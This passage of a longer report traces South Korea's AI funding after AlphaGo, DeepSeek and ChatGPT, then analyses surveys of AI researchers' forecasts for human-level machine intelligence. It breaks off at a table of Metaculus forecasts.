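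There is firmer evidence that the government was working on AI policy before anyone outside DeepMind knew much about AlphaGo. *인공지능 분야 국가경쟁력 제고 및 사업화 혁신 방안* (2015) proposed ways to make the country more competitive in AI and turn research into business. 오, 윤 and colleagues at ETRI, a state electronics laboratory, prepared the study between August and December 2015 and delivered it to the council that advises the president on science. DeepMind did not announce AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui until January 2016. In 2017 an economist at Hanyang University told the South China Morning Post that the government had paid little attention to AI before the match. That may be true of its spending, but the 2015 study suggests that the subject had at least reached the president's advisers.

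Other ministries acted in the same weeks. On 14 March the industry ministry held a meeting on AI and said it would raise yearly research funding for robots, self-driving cars and drones from 13 billion won to 20 billion. According to the ETNews reporter Kim, a committee under the prime minister added AI to the national technology strategy on 13 May. The committee planned to bring two systems to market by 2018: Exo-Brain for language and Deep View for images. Research institutes were already developing both. In August the government made AI one of its five national projects for growth and assigned it 768 billion won. Some or all of this money may have overlapped with the trillion won, so adding the two figures could count the same money twice.

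Korean officials seem to have had proposals ready when the shock came, much like supporters of the American education act in 1958. The match probably sped up plans for the institute, helped secure the extra quarter of a trillion won, and made AI something the president had to talk about. The last effect may have mattered most, because the match made AI familiar to voters.

### Criticism of the plan

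Scientists immediately objected to who would get the money. A machine-learning professor, speaking anonymously, told Nature of being "very sorry" that the government wanted to invest mostly in industry and not universities. The professor said companies would get useful applications from the investment but were not interested in the research itself. This complaint was about the new money; in the existing 2016 budget, 88 per cent of direct research spending went to basic and early-stage work, according to 이's figures. Lee Min-hwa, a professor at KAIST, the country's leading science university, told ETNews that projects using open-source software would do more than large government-led programmes, and that the rules on data and cloud computing urgently needed to change.

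Ten years later, Korean journalists still thought the response had been hasty. 지디넷코리아's *[알파고 10년 ①] 이세돌, 韓 AI 출발점됐다* (2026), the first part of ZDNet Korea's anniversary series, compares the response to last-minute cramming for an exam. Companies rushed to open AI departments, ministries to budget for them, and both favoured visible results over basic technology. Limits on university places kept the supply of specialists low, and many of the best graduates left for better pay abroad. Companies that had bought AI systems because of the "AlphaGo trend" often earned little from them and became sceptical of the technology.

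This account is plausible, but hindsight probably makes it harsher. By 2026 people knew that American companies had built the leading language models, so anything South Korea did in 2016 was likely to look inadequate. A slower, better-designed plan might not have produced a Korean rival to ChatGPT either. The complaint about specialists is more convincing because people were already making it soon after the match. In 2017 a KAIST computing professor said the country's AI had changed little, though government, businesses and the media had at least begun to see its importance.

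### From AlphaGo to the "fourth industrial revolution"

The National Assembly impeached Park in a corruption scandal on 9 December 2016, and the Constitutional Court removed her the following March, before she could carry out the plan. While she was suspended from her duties, the ministries still jointly issued a long-term plan on 27 December 2016 for an "intelligent information society" in response to the fourth industrial revolution.

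The phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" had become popular at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2016, two months before the AlphaGo match. *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies* (Sung and Hwang, 2017) observes that both the phrase and the term AI became widely known among ordinary Koreans after the match. Politicians used the phrase in the May 2017 election. The winner, Moon Jae-in, proposed a Fourth Industrial Revolution Committee, and his rival Ahn Cheol-soo, a former software entrepreneur, attacked the proposal as control from above. Im Il, a professor of information systems at Yonsei University, told Korea Exposé that candidates used the term to present themselves as experts in industry and economics.

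As the slogan spread, the policy had less and less to do with AlphaGo. Moon's officials began their own fourth industrial revolution plan (translated by JETRO, Japan's trade agency) with a description of chronic low growth and youth unemployment. They cited central bank estimates that potential growth had fallen from 3.7 per cent a year in 2006–2010 to 2.8 per cent in 2016–2020. A government with those problems would have looked for new industries even if Lee Sedol had won.

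The shared institute opened in October 2016, according to a timeline from SPRi, a software policy institute. That was several months later than the science ministry had planned. The shared institute does not seem to have become the "pivot" of national AI research that the ministry had promised. ZDNet Korea's accounts of the decade's mistakes and of government policy do not mention it, which would be odd if it had been central.

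In May 2018 the government announced a new strategy to invest 2.2 trillion won in AI by 2022, according to Telecompaper's *South Korea to invest KRW 2.2 trillion in AI sector by 2022* (2018). The plan included training 5,000 specialists. OpenGov Asia described it as a response to competitors' investment and noted that the Chinese city of Tianjin alone had just announced AI funds of 100 billion yuan, nearly eight times as much.

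Moon made AI a personal theme in October 2019. In a speech published in *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Moon, 2019), he praised Korean smart factories and AI start-ups. The Korea Times (2019) reported that he promised 1.7 trillion won for data, networks and AI, 50 per cent more than in 2019. A full national strategy followed in December, covering infrastructure, AI education for the whole population and ethical standards.

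These sums come from plans and budgets, so they are weak evidence of what the government finally spent on AI. Adding them up would also count some money twice, because the 2016 and 2018 plans overlapped, and would include money for networks, which were part of Moon's 1.7 trillion. AI budgets very likely rose between 2016 and 2020, but the share that went to AI in a narrow sense and the share that the match caused are much harder to estimate.

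### After ChatGPT

Naver had announced a large Korean-language model, HyperCLOVA, in May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT came out. Like Baidu in China, it already had the basic technology but no comparable product in public use. The Korean government responded to ChatGPT in April 2023 with a plan to make the country's very large models more competitive. Naver released HyperCLOVA's successor, HyperCLOVA X, that August.

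Investors were slower to respond. Five months after ChatGPT's release, many of the companies that might have been expected to benefit from the excitement had not. Asia Business Daily's *Future Food AI... 70% Have Not Received External Investment*, published the same month, described a funding drought that had begun the year before. Some AI start-ups were cutting staff or struggling to survive, and critics thought the government's support was too small to revive investment.

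The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, a general law on promoting and regulating AI, in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Lawmakers had introduced AI bills before ChatGPT's release, but the chatbot very likely made the subject more urgent. A campaigner interviewed in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)* complained that the science ministry, which led the drafting, had excluded civil society groups.

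The largest sums came later still, and the first of them followed a different shock, the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a cheap and capable model in January 2025. On 20 February 2025 the National AI Committee approved a programme to expand computing power, set out in 국가인공지능위원회's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025) ("Strengthening national AI capability by expanding computing infrastructure"). Officials justified the programme by saying that the "DeepSeek storm" had set off a new phase of competition, and they judged that Korean models were still more than a year behind American ones.

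In April the ministries followed up with *‘국가 AI역량 강화방안’ 후속조치* (관계부처 합동, 2025), which accompanied a request for about 1.8 trillion won in extra AI spending. This single supplementary budget request was almost twice Park's five-year total. About four-fifths of it, 1.46 trillion won, was for the equivalent of 10,000 advanced GPUs, the chips used to train and run large models. The ministries wanted the GPUs before the end of the year.

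Lee Jae-myung became president in June 2025, after the removal of Yoon Suk Yeol, and made AI much more prominent. Five of his government's 123 national tasks are about AI, according to 김 (2026), *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* ("Trends in government support for AI"). One is to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The 2026 budget includes 9.9 trillion won for AI, and the government wants 37,000 GPUs by the end of the year and 260,000 in the long run, according to the second part of ZDNet Korea's series, 지디넷코리아's *[알파고 10년 ②] 챗GPT 충격에 깨어난 한국…AI 경쟁 속 질주* (2026).

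| Announced | Won | Period | Mainly for | Reason given at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 1 trillion | 2016–2020 | AI research | The AlphaGo shock |
| May 2018 | 2.2 trillion | To 2022 | AI research and specialists | Competitors' spending |
| April 2025 | 1.8 trillion | 2025, supplementary | GPUs | DeepSeek |
| 2026 budget | 9.9 trillion | 2026 | AI across government | Becoming a top-three AI power |

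The 2026 budget is about fifty times the annual spending in Park's plan. This comparison overstates the growth, because Park's figure was for research and the 2026 figure also covers chips, public services and the use of AI in industry. The increase is still very large even with a generous allowance for that difference.

The government has had trouble turning the money into results. Bizhankook's *The Decisive Reason Why No One Bid on the '2.5 Trillion Won'* reported that no company bid in either of the first two rounds for a national AI computing centre worth at least 2 trillion won. Bizhankook's *Government-led AI Bubble?* found that fourteen AI projects had skipped the usual feasibility studies and that ministries were competing to run the same schemes, echoing the complaints about 2016.

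The science ministry also picked five companies to build Korean foundation models (large models that others can adapt for many tasks), planning to eliminate all but two in stages. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud and the game company NC's AI business. Both declined the ministry's offer of a second chance, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). Naver, which had a large Korean model before ChatGPT, is therefore no longer part of the government's main effort to build Korean models.

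### Did officials credit ChatGPT?

ZDNet Korea's headline for its second article describes a country woken by the "ChatGPT shock", but officials have rarely put it that way. The background summary in 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), Lee Jae-myung's action plan for 2026–2028, presents AI as the way to return to economic growth and cites American and Chinese AI plans from July 2025, but does not mention ChatGPT. Kim (2025), an AI policy director at the state agency NIA, comes closest to crediting ChatGPT. His slides for an international meeting begin a timeline of AI with "LLM Popularization" (LLM stands for large language model) in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. The next entry, for January 2025, is high performance at low cost, presumably a reference to DeepSeek. But he lists low growth, falling birth rates and an ageing society as the reasons the country needs AI.

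ChatGPT's influence in South Korea was probably large but mostly indirect. DeepSeek alarmed officials because it made a cheap rival to the kind of product that OpenAI had made famous, so without ChatGPT it might not have alarmed them. But the first of the very large budgets came more than two years after ChatGPT's release. The largest came under a new president, and a different winner of the June 2025 election might have spent less. Park's announcement is easier to trace to a single event, since she made it two days after the AlphaGo match and cited the match as her reason, but it involved far less new money.

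South Korea's plans, like China's, are about the country's international standing in AI. South Korea could reach its goal of joining the top three countries whether general AI arrives in five years or fifty.

Lee Sedol's remarks at the tenth anniversary offer a little evidence about timing. In a post for Google Korea's blog, reported in 세계일보's *이세돌 "알파고, AI 시대 미리 보여준 사건"*, he wrote that AlphaGo had shown in advance that the AI era would soon be real. Days earlier, a Korean start-up had invited him back to the hotel where he lost. There he talked to its AI system, which built a working Go program in about twenty minutes without his writing any code. He thought the program was probably stronger than the AlphaGo he had played. According to The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it*, he said nobody could have imagined such a thing only three or four years earlier.

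These are one man's memories, and both companies had something to promote. Still, the second remark is hard to reconcile with the first. ChatGPT came out roughly three or four years before March 2026. If Lee could not have imagined such a system then, losing to AlphaGo six years earlier had not led him to expect it. By April 2026, when he met DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis again in Seoul, he was also worried about where AI was going. He says in The Korea Herald's *Rivals reunite in Seoul a decade after AlphaGo showdown* (2026) that AI can be a partner for humanity but that people must take care not to lose control of it.

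## Researchers' forecasts before and after AlphaGo

The Chinese and South Korean plans set no date for general AI, but surveys since 1972 have asked AI researchers when they expect it. AlphaGo won at Go years earlier than some well-known experts had predicted, although a few forecasts were close. There is no sign that its win made researchers as a group expect general AI sooner, but this finding is weak because nobody asked the same kind of researchers the same question before and after the match.

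### Forecasts about Go

The ten-year forecast that people usually quote came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs before AlphaGo, and gave his estimate to *Wired*. Go programs had been improving by about one dan (a grade for strong players) a year, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years after the book came out.

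Others had expected Go programs to surpass people sooner. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage collected some of their forecasts in his essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which the Future of Life Institute reposted on 8 March 2016, the day before the first game in Seoul. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved one form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted that they would overtake people in four years, which was one year too early.

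These forecasts' accuracy depends little on which match we count as the point when AI surpassed the best human players. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. Measured against that date, Yamashita's forecast was off by two years, Bowling's was still right, and Bostrom's decade was still about seven years too long.

Brundage objected that nobody had properly surveyed Go experts, so the claim that their forecasts were off by a decade relied on cherry-picked opinions. His objection is fair, but he chose his own examples after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. He also conceded that progress had slowed after Yamashita's forecast, and that anyone who repeated the forecast in early 2015 would probably have given a later date. Yamashita may have been partly lucky. AlphaGo surprised some people who knew computer Go very well, but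 we don't know what the typical specialist expected.

For people following the field closely, much of the surprise came in January 2016, with the news that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. From early February, users of the public forecasting sites Metaculus and Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo roughly a 65 per cent chance of beating Lee, and that figure stayed fairly stable until the match.

### Hardware, data and people

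Brundage thought the win over Fan Hui was impressive but less sudden than it looked. His argument depends on how AlphaGo chose its moves. One neural network suggested promising moves, and another estimated who was winning. A search program explored how the game might continue. With more processors, the search could examine more continuations in the same time.

DeepMind used far more processors than its rivals. Brundage found no earlier Go program that ran on more than about 36 CPUs (ordinary computer processors). Facebook's was the only rival program he knew of that definitely used GPUs as well.

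| System | CPUs | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's Go program, largest version | 8 | 64 |
| AlphaGo, smallest reported version | 48 | 1 |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 | 280 |

DeepMind had published the estimated strength of each version as an Elo rating, a scale also used in chess. Under the usual formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score on average 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>) points a game. The smallest AlphaGo was rated about 2,200 and the largest well over 3,000. For a gap of 800 points, the expected score is 0.99, so the largest version should beat the smallest about 99 times in 100. Hardware alone had taken the program from amateur to professional strength. Brundage thought the smallest version was only slightly better than Crazy Stone, and possibly no better than the newest version of Zen, another leading program.

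Brundage made similar adjustments for data and people. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo on a large collection of games from an online Go server, which he suspected had helped a lot. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two. Facebook's program was also improving quickly with neural networks, gaining two or three dan in a few months. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend in reported results, but might not have been ahead of a trend that accounted for the extra resources.

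He also used the argument to predict the result of the match. DeepMind had tested its versions at two seconds a move. He extended the relation between GPUs and Elo rating to about five minutes a move, closer to the conditions in Seoul, and got a rating of around 3,500, about Lee's level. Since DeepMind was improving the program in other ways too, he gave it a very good chance of winning. He made this forecast before the match, so it deserves more credit than an explanation offered afterward would.

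The hardware argument has gaps, however. Nobody had run Crazy Stone or Zen on 1,920 CPUs, so we can't tell how much they would have gained. DeepMind also reported that without any search, AlphaGo's networks played about as well as the best earlier programs, which simulated thousands of games. That result is hard to attribute to the processors AlphaGo used during play, though training the networks took weeks of computing.

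Brundage's adjustments explain the surprise, but it still matters for forecasting. Bostrom's extrapolation failed partly because a very rich company took up a problem that much smaller teams had been working on. If companies can do the same elsewhere, trends from small projects will be poor guides there too. Brundage accepted much of this. He wanted forecasts to state how much effort, data and hardware they assumed, and he took AlphaGo as evidence that its methods would keep improving with more of each. But he did not think this amounted to much progress towards general systems.

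### Yudkowsky's reading and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. On 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result, he wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He thought that AlphaGo, unlike Deep Blue's chess win over Garry Kasparov or self-driving cars, was a sign that general AI might be close.

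He noted that Go masters rely heavily on intuition, which he attributed to a general way of learning in the human brain. Chess-style search had never worked well on Go, but neural networks now did. DeepMind had also used a single design to learn many different Atari video games. He thought these results together suggested that human intelligence was less complicated than people supposed, and that existing algorithms had begun to capture something basic about it. He did not claim that AlphaGo's methods would be enough for general AI.

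During the Lee match, Yudkowsky (2016) noted in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that AlphaGo had gone from beating Fan to beating Lee in five months, and he expected AI progress to come in similar jumps. He thought programs spend very little time near human level: "AI is either overwhelmingly stupider or overwhelmingly smarter than you." After Lee won the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note saying that AlphaGo's loss had surprised him and had at least partly invalidated the post. He now thought that programs might spend longer than he had assumed at the stage where they are mostly superhuman but a person can still sometimes beat them.

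Brundage also thought human skill spanned a fairly narrow range, but he based this on how much one program had improved with extra hardware, whereas Yudkowsky credited a major insight at one company. The range is narrow only near the top. Grace estimated that Go programs took more than thirty years to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best player.

In an early 2016 thread on LessWrong, a forum that often discusses Yudkowsky's ideas, readers disagreed about how much the Fan Hui result meant for general AI. One replied, "His argument proves too much." People could have made the same argument when programs beat the best checkers or chess players, since chess masters use the same brains as Go masters.

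This objection has good historical support. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, quotes an account of early AI scientists who believed that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human thought. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, and the program that beat the champion could do little besides play chess.

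Yudkowsky had a partial answer, because he had already said that Deep Blue was not a warning sign. He was impressed that AlphaGo had learned to play, whereas programmers had written much of Deep Blue's chess knowledge by hand. The more damaging replies were therefore about what AlphaGo had learned and how. In Go, both players see the whole board, nothing depends on chance, and a program can generate endless practice games with clear results. People often learn from a single example or with little feedback, and one commenter wrote that researchers generally did not know how to make neural networks do this without extensive engineering for each task. Another commenter thought the result was no more informative than Google's success in 2012 on ImageNet, a test of image recognition.

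Some commenters agreed with Yudkowsky. One estimated that a top professional plays or reads between 100,000 and a million games over a career. AlphaGo had started from 160,000 human games, so the commenter thought it had not needed much more data than a person and could process it far faster. He thought an expert-level AI programmer might be much closer than people assumed. His comparison understates the data AlphaGo used because it leaves out the games the program played against itself.

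The sceptics were right that winning at Go did not require general intelligence, but they had less reason to be confident that neural networks would stay limited to well-defined problems like Go. Yudkowsky gave no date for general AI in either post, and the people in the thread were not a representative sample of researchers.

### What researchers said in May and June 2016

The best evidence of researchers' forecasts after the match is a survey that Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They invited 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 per cent) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The earliest responses came seven weeks after Lee's last game.

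Most gave forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the strict standard that covers every task. Each person gave three points, such as the years by which HLMI had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve *F<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) to each person's answers, showing the probability that HLMI would exist by year *t*. They then averaged the *n* curves:

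*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) × [*F*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) + … + *F<sub>n</sub>*(*t*)]

This aggregate forecast reached a 10 per cent probability after nine years and 50 per cent after 45 years, in 2061. A smaller group forecast the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their aggregate forecast reached 50 per cent after 122 years.

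These answers are hard to reconcile. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI, but the researchers put it 77 years later. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account by the research group that helped run the survey, describes another inconsistency. Asked when HLMI would have a 50 per cent chance, researchers gave a median answer of 40 years away. Asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, they gave a median answer of 30 per cent. If wording alone can move forecasts this much, even a fairly large effect from AlphaGo would be hard to detect unless researchers were asked identical questions before and after it.

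Respondents also estimated when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones. Each person saw only a few, so the groups are small.

| Milestone | Respondents | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human StarCraft 2 players at least half the time | 24 | 6 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 36 | 8.2 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 42 | 9.6 |
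| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 42 | 17.6 |
| Write a New York Times best-seller | 27 | 33 |
| Prove new theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals | 31 | 43.4 |

Respondents read in the Go question that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had probably played 50,000 in his life. Weeks after AlphaGo's win, they expected it to be nearly twice as long before a program could win with a human amount of practice as before one could write a good school essay. They evidently did not think AlphaGo had shown that machines could learn as efficiently as people, which was close to what the sceptics on LessWrong had argued.

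Sixty-seven per cent of researchers said that progress in their field had been faster in the second half of their careers, and 10 per cent said it had been faster in the first half. But the median career was six years, so the second half covered about three years of advances in image recognition, speech and translation as well as Go.

### Why the survey cannot measure AlphaGo's effect

The effect of the match can't be measured, because no survey asked a similar group the same question shortly before it. The closest large survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), collected answers from 170 people in 2012 and 2013. Their median year for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI was 2040, about two decades earlier than in the survey conducted in 2016. Taken at face value, the two surveys suggest that researchers came to expect HLMI later during a period that included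 AlphaGo.

The survey by Grace and colleagues produced later dates than Müller and Bostrom's partly because it defined HLMI more strictly. Müller and Bostrom defined it as a machine that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human." Grace and colleagues required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and pointed out that easier definitions should produce earlier dates. AI Impacts still found the later dates surprising, given how much machine learning had improved between the two surveys.

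The two surveys also asked different people. The largest group in Müller and Bostrom's sample was 72 attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence, who were likely to take the idea seriously and gave a median of 2040. The 29 respondents from the hundred most-cited AI authors gave a median of 2050. The median answer to the most similar question in the 2016 survey was 2057. Comparing that with the most-cited authors' median reduces the gap from seventeen years to seven, before allowing for the harder definition.

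A survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh allows a slightly better comparison. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) used Müller and Bostrom's easier definition but sought a larger sample of experts. The AI experts gave a median of 2061 and the robotics experts 2065, so experts after AlphaGo gave later dates than even the most-cited authors had given before it. The difference may still come from who answered, since 29 people is a very small baseline, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if AlphaGo had persuaded the field that general AI was close.

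In early March 2016, around the time of the match, the main American association for AI asked 193 of its fellows when "superintelligence" would arrive, meaning something much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. It sent the question on behalf of Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. He reported in MIT Technology Review (2016) that 80 fellows replied over the next week or so. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 67 per cent chose "more than 25 years".

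Etzioni wanted a more accurate picture of expert opinion than Müller and Bostrom had provided. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the AI researcher Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni's result was what Müller and Bostrom's data would have predicted, and that he had ticked "more than 25 years" himself. That category is so broad that the survey is also nearly useless for detecting a reaction to AlphaGo. A fellow who cut her estimate from eighty years to thirty after watching the first three games would have ticked the same box before and after.

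### The gap between Asia and North America

In the 2016 survey, respondents from Asia gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance within 30 years, while those from North America gave it the same chance within 74 years. For China and the United States, the countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 and 76 years. AlphaGo may have contributed to this difference. The match had drawn huge audiences in East Asia and little attention in the United States, so Asian researchers may have reacted to it more strongly.

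But there is no earlier figure for either region, so the gap could be much older than AlphaGo. "Asian" also meant that someone had taken an undergraduate degree in Asia. Many of these researchers were working or studying elsewhere by 2016, and may have followed the match alongside their North American colleagues.

The gap between Asian and North American respondents also varied by question. It was less than half a year for when machines could replace truck drivers, about ten years for surgeons, and 64 years for full automation. Europeans gave the earliest forecast for the automation of AI research, at 80 years, compared with 109 for Asians and 124 for North Americans. Regional differences in how people interpret questions about the distant future might explain these gaps at least as well as the AlphaGo match does.

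### The 2019 survey

A later survey showed little sign that AlphaGo had a delayed effect on researchers' forecasts. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed a population similar to that of the 2016 survey, mostly in September and October 2019. By then AlphaGo had also beaten Ke Jie, and DeepMind had built a stronger version that learned only by playing itself. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. When Zhang and colleagues re-analysed the 2016 answers with their own averaging method, they got 2058.

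However, the 2019 definition was easier to meet. Machines needed to do only "almost all" economically relevant tasks, meaning more than 90 per cent, better than the median person paid to do them. An easier target should be reached sooner, so if anything, researchers may have become slightly more cautious since 2016.

Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. These people saw the original definition both times, so this is the cleanest comparison available. Their aggregate forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant and may be noise. Some of them may also have been excited in the spring of 2016 and calmed down since.

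The regional gap was still there in 2019. After adjusting for other personal characteristics, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia predicted waiting times 49 per cent shorter than those with degrees from North America. This makes brief excitement about AlphaGo a less likely explanation for the 2016 gap, though lasting excitement could still explain it.

Forecasts for particular tasks did change. In 2019 researchers expected an AI to write a New York Times best-seller by 2034. Zhang and colleagues give the 2016 survey's forecast as 2059, though Grace and colleagues' own figure was 2049. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the change might reflect recent advances in language models. Researchers could therefore revise a forecast substantially in response to news about that task without changing their date for human-level AI. AlphaGo may have affected forecasts about games in the same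 way.

The two surveys make a large, delayed shift after mid-2016 unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about the weeks around the match. If AlphaGo had cut researchers' estimates by ten years in March 2016 and the change had lasted, both surveys would include it and would look just as flat. Walsh's late dates count against a shift of that size, but not decisively. Researchers may also have reacted immediately, with the effect partly fading by May. AlphaGo probably had little effect on researchers' dates for general AI. Those dates did change later, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were conducted before and after ChatGPT's release.

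## AGI forecasts before and after ChatGPT

AI researchers surveyed in October 2023 predicted much earlier dates for high-level machine intelligence than those surveyed in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT and the models that soon followed it probably caused most of the change, but ChatGPT's own share is hard to estimate. Forecasters on the public site Metaculus had already made most of their shift to earlier dates in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT's release.

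### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in June to August 2022, when 738 researchers answered, and in October 2023, when 2,778 did. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. For the full automation of labour, it moved from 2164 to 2116. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one about full automation (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

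The surveys are easier to compare by how long respondents expected to wait. If nobody changes their predicted date, the wait gets one year shorter every year.

| Survey | 50% year for HLMI | Wait for HLMI | Wait for full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 122 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 93 years |

Between 2016 and 2022 the wait for HLMI fell by seven years while six years passed, so researchers' views had hardly changed. It then fell by 14 years in about 14 months. (Grace and colleagues give the 2022 wait as 37 years, a difference too small to matter.)

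The forecast year for a 10 per cent chance of HLMI moved only from 2029 to 2027, but this cut the wait from about seven years to four, or by roughly 43 per cent. The wait for a 50 per cent chance fell by 37 per cent (13 years earlier), and the wait for full automation fell by 35 per cent (48 years earlier). Researchers seem to have shortened their whole timescale by more than a third. The change for full automation is less striking because that forecast had moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 for no obvious reason.

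The shift is unlikely to be due to chance. As in 2016, some respondents gave years and others gave probabilities. Among those who gave years, Grace and colleagues found a statistically significant change for both HLMI (*p* = .0001) and full automation (*p* = .0052). The form of the question still made a bigger difference than the events of that year. In 2023, respondents who gave years put HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. But both surveys used both forms, and even 34 years was shorter than the combined forecast from 2022.

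The two surveys also had different respondents. AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six conferences and journals in 2023, when it also offered each respondent 50 dollars. People from the four new venues gave similar answers to people from the original two, so the wider invitation probably did not cause the shift. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia, who tend to expect HLMI sooner, were less likely than average to respond in 2023, which would make the 2047 date slightly too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that these surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field, which would make the dates too early. If either bias was about the same size in both years, it would affect the change between 2022 and 2023 much less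 than the dates themselves.

A better test would have been to ask the same people twice, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2019.

### How much of the shift belongs to ChatGPT

During the 14 months between the surveys, OpenAI also released a much stronger model, GPT-4 (March 2023), and Microsoft, Google and Anthropic released their own chatbots. Many well-known people signed two open letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. Any of these events could have changed researchers' forecasts.

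In March and April 2022, AI companies announced several striking results: PaLM, a very large language model from Google; DALL-E 2, an OpenAI system that makes pictures from descriptions; and Chinchilla, DeepMind's demonstration that companies had been training language models inefficiently. Researchers answered the 2022 survey two to four months later and still gave 2060, so these results had almost no visible effect on their forecasts. This suggests that strong results alone weren't enough to change researchers' dates, and that whatever did change them probably happened after the summer of 2022.

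The change in forecasts also seems to have come from outside most researchers' own specialities. In 2022, 56 per cent said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it. In 2023, 60 per cent said so, a small rise compared with the 13-year change in the HLMI forecast. This evidence is only suggestive, because half a career spans several years and one remarkable year might barely affect the answers.

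In both years, the median respondent gave about an even chance to the argument that once AI did nearly all research, it would soon speed up technological progress more than tenfold. Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less than the forecast for HLMI. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% year moved one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. A few forecasts changed a great deal. AI Impacts notes that the date for a *New York Times* best-seller moved to about 2030, and that researchers expected machines to be able to take over the researchers' own occupation 25 years sooner than they had in 2022. But of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, forecasts for 15 had moved later.

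ChatGPT may have changed minds partly by showing researchers what language models could already do. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* found tasks in the 2022 data that respondents had put about five years away but ChatGPT could do within months. AI had clearly mastered at least one of them before AI Impacts published the results. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay in Asterisk, praises how well the 2016 forecasts held up but is much less favorable about those from 2022. If many researchers had an outdated view of language models in 2022, a free chatbot could have changed their forecasts without being much of a technical advance.

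GPT-4 is the main reason not to attribute the whole revision in AGI forecasts to ChatGPT. OpenAI has said that it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. The stronger model would very likely have come out in 2023 even without ChatGPT, giving researchers a good reason to revise their forecasts. ChatGPT probably made the revision earlier and larger, but the surveys cannot separate its effect from GPT-4's.

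### Metaculus moved first

Anyone can submit forecasts on Metaculus, which combines them into a community median that gives recent ones more weight. Two of its questions are often quoted as forecasts of AGI. One is about when someone will announce a "weakly general" AI, meaning a single system that passes several tests. It must do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and pass a form of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to seem human in conversation. The other is about "general" AI, a harder standard that also requires skill with robots.

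The easier question sets a much lower standard than HLMI. In April 2022, Ryan Carey warned in the comments on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* that the question consisted of four tasks AI had already almost solved, and that a system could pass without being able to automate all human work.

These are readings of the median for weakly general AI:

| When | Community median |
|---|---|
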